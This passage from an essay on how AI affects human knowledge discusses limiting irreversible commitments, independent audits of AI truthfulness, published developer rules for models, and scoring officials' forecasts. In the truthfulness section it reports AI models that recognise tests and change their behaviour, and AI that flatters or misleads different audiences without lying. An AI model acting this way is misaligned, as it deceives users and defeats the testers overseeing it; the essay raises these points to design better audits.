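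AI could do some of the pooling, for example by turning a programmer's private conversation into a public explanation, if the programmer agrees. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues found that AI systems that combine knowledge on one topic or from one community reliably improve learning. Companies may still prefer to build one system for everyone because it is cheaper, and they may prefer not to share what they learn from users.

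### Making mistakes reversible

If people's beliefs get worse anyway, societies can try to stop people from making the damage permanent. Christiano has suggested restricting binding commitments, because he blames most of the avoidable loss on people locking in mistaken views. For example, a rich man might order his AI to spend his fortune on one cause forever, even if he later changes his mind. Inheritance law already limits similar wishes. English common law developed a rule against perpetuities to stop owners from controlling property indefinitely after death, and courts can redirect a charity's money if its original purpose becomes impossible.

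A waiting period is the mildest restriction, but it would not be enough. If it prevented a third of the irreversible mistakes made by careless people like Charlie in the earlier example, their chance of making at least one over 30 years would fall from 26% to 18%, but over 300 years it would still be 87%, down from 95%. If people live that long or leave their instructions to AI, governments would have to ban some commitments altogether.

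However, people also need binding commitments for good purposes. Two rivals may be willing to disarm only if neither can back out. Someone would have to decide which commitments to allow, and a government with that power could allow those that protect its own mistakes while forbidding those that protect anyone else's.

### Testing whether AI tells the truth

Finnveden wants independent organisations to publish reports on AI truthfulness. They could estimate what share of an AI's statements are true, debatable or false, and check whether it contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. They could ask it pairs of similar questions, only one of which affects the developer's profits or a political dispute, and see whether it answers that one more evasively. They could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the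 AI. This test would detect an AI that misleads people without saying anything false.

Such reports would make it much easier to choose a good adviser. In the earlier model of accurate and flattering advisers, the accurate one always won if more than about 11% of people tested both. Reading a published test would work just as well as testing them personally, if people trusted the testers and cared about the results.

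Developers can train an AI to do well on a known test, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which AI models recognised they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Testers could therefore use disguised questions taken from ordinary conversations. It is harder to test an AI on political disputes, because people disagree about the correct answers. Finnveden suggests letting many organisations with different political loyalties check an AI's methods, or train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether the answers converge.

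He also proposes laws against paying a developer to make its AI favour you, and against AI that systematically tells different audiences contradictory things. A law against blatant falsehoods could help if courts applied it fairly and only to clear cases, but he warns that it could be very harmful if politicians used it to push their agendas. A government that controlled what counted as true could lock in its errors for everyone.

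### What developers tell their models to do

Some developers publish rules on how their models should treat users' beliefs. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to help people reason well and reach their own conclusions, and to be cautious about promoting its own views. It allows for people relying on AI for many things, as they do on a good doctor or encyclopedia, but tells Claude to consider whether they would approve of that reliance on reflection. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells a model not to flatter users or steer them towards its own agenda.

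Finnveden recommends publishing these rules so that outsiders can compare them with what the models do. But models may not follow the rules, and developers have a commercial reason to be lenient, because users often like the conversations the rules are meant to prevent.

Even a model that followed the rules perfectly might not help with the loss of incentives. On reflection, the fund manager would probably approve of relying on her AI, since it makes her richer and saves her time. The harm comes when she advises the minister, and a rule that protects her independence doesn't require her to know anything about government debt. A model could offer to explain its trades and point out her mistakes, but she would still have to choose to listen.

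### Who should bear the cost of error?

Many people would object that nobody should have to suffer for their mistakes when a machine could prevent them. Christiano himself calls some of his ideas paternalistic. He has considered temporary restrictions that would end once people had shown a fairly high level of competence. Tests of competence have been abused before. Southern US states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, and officials decided who passed.

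Denying people AI so that they keep studying would also hurt the poor most. In the earlier example, Rosa and Walter both bet on the wrong odds without AI. Rosa was ruined, with $54 left, while Walter still had a comfortable $352,000.

This objection is decisive against making ordinary people handle their own savings or medical decisions just to keep them alert, because their mistakes mainly hurt themselves and AI can prevent those mistakes. The objection is much weaker for people whose mistakes hurt others. Removing a minister who misjudged a debt crisis is meant to protect the public, as is revoking a negligent surgeon's licence. Societies could therefore ask more of people with more power, and set any penalties in proportion to wealth, as Finland does with some traffic fines.

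The penalties would have to depend on what these people believe as well as on how their decisions turn out. British rules make banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for years, so that later losses can reduce them. But if AI makes the loans well, a banker who doesn't understand them will still collect her whole bonus. To give her a reason to learn, the bank would have to ask for her own forecasts before she saw the AI's, score them later, and let the scores affect her pay. A parliament could do the same with ministers' forecasts of inflation or hospital waiting times and publish the results.

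Scoring works only for questions whose answers can be checked, and it takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. Higher stakes hardly improved the Nairobi students' answers but might do more for ministers and bankers, who could look things up and ask for help. Ministers and bankers also have the most influence over whether such rules are adopted.
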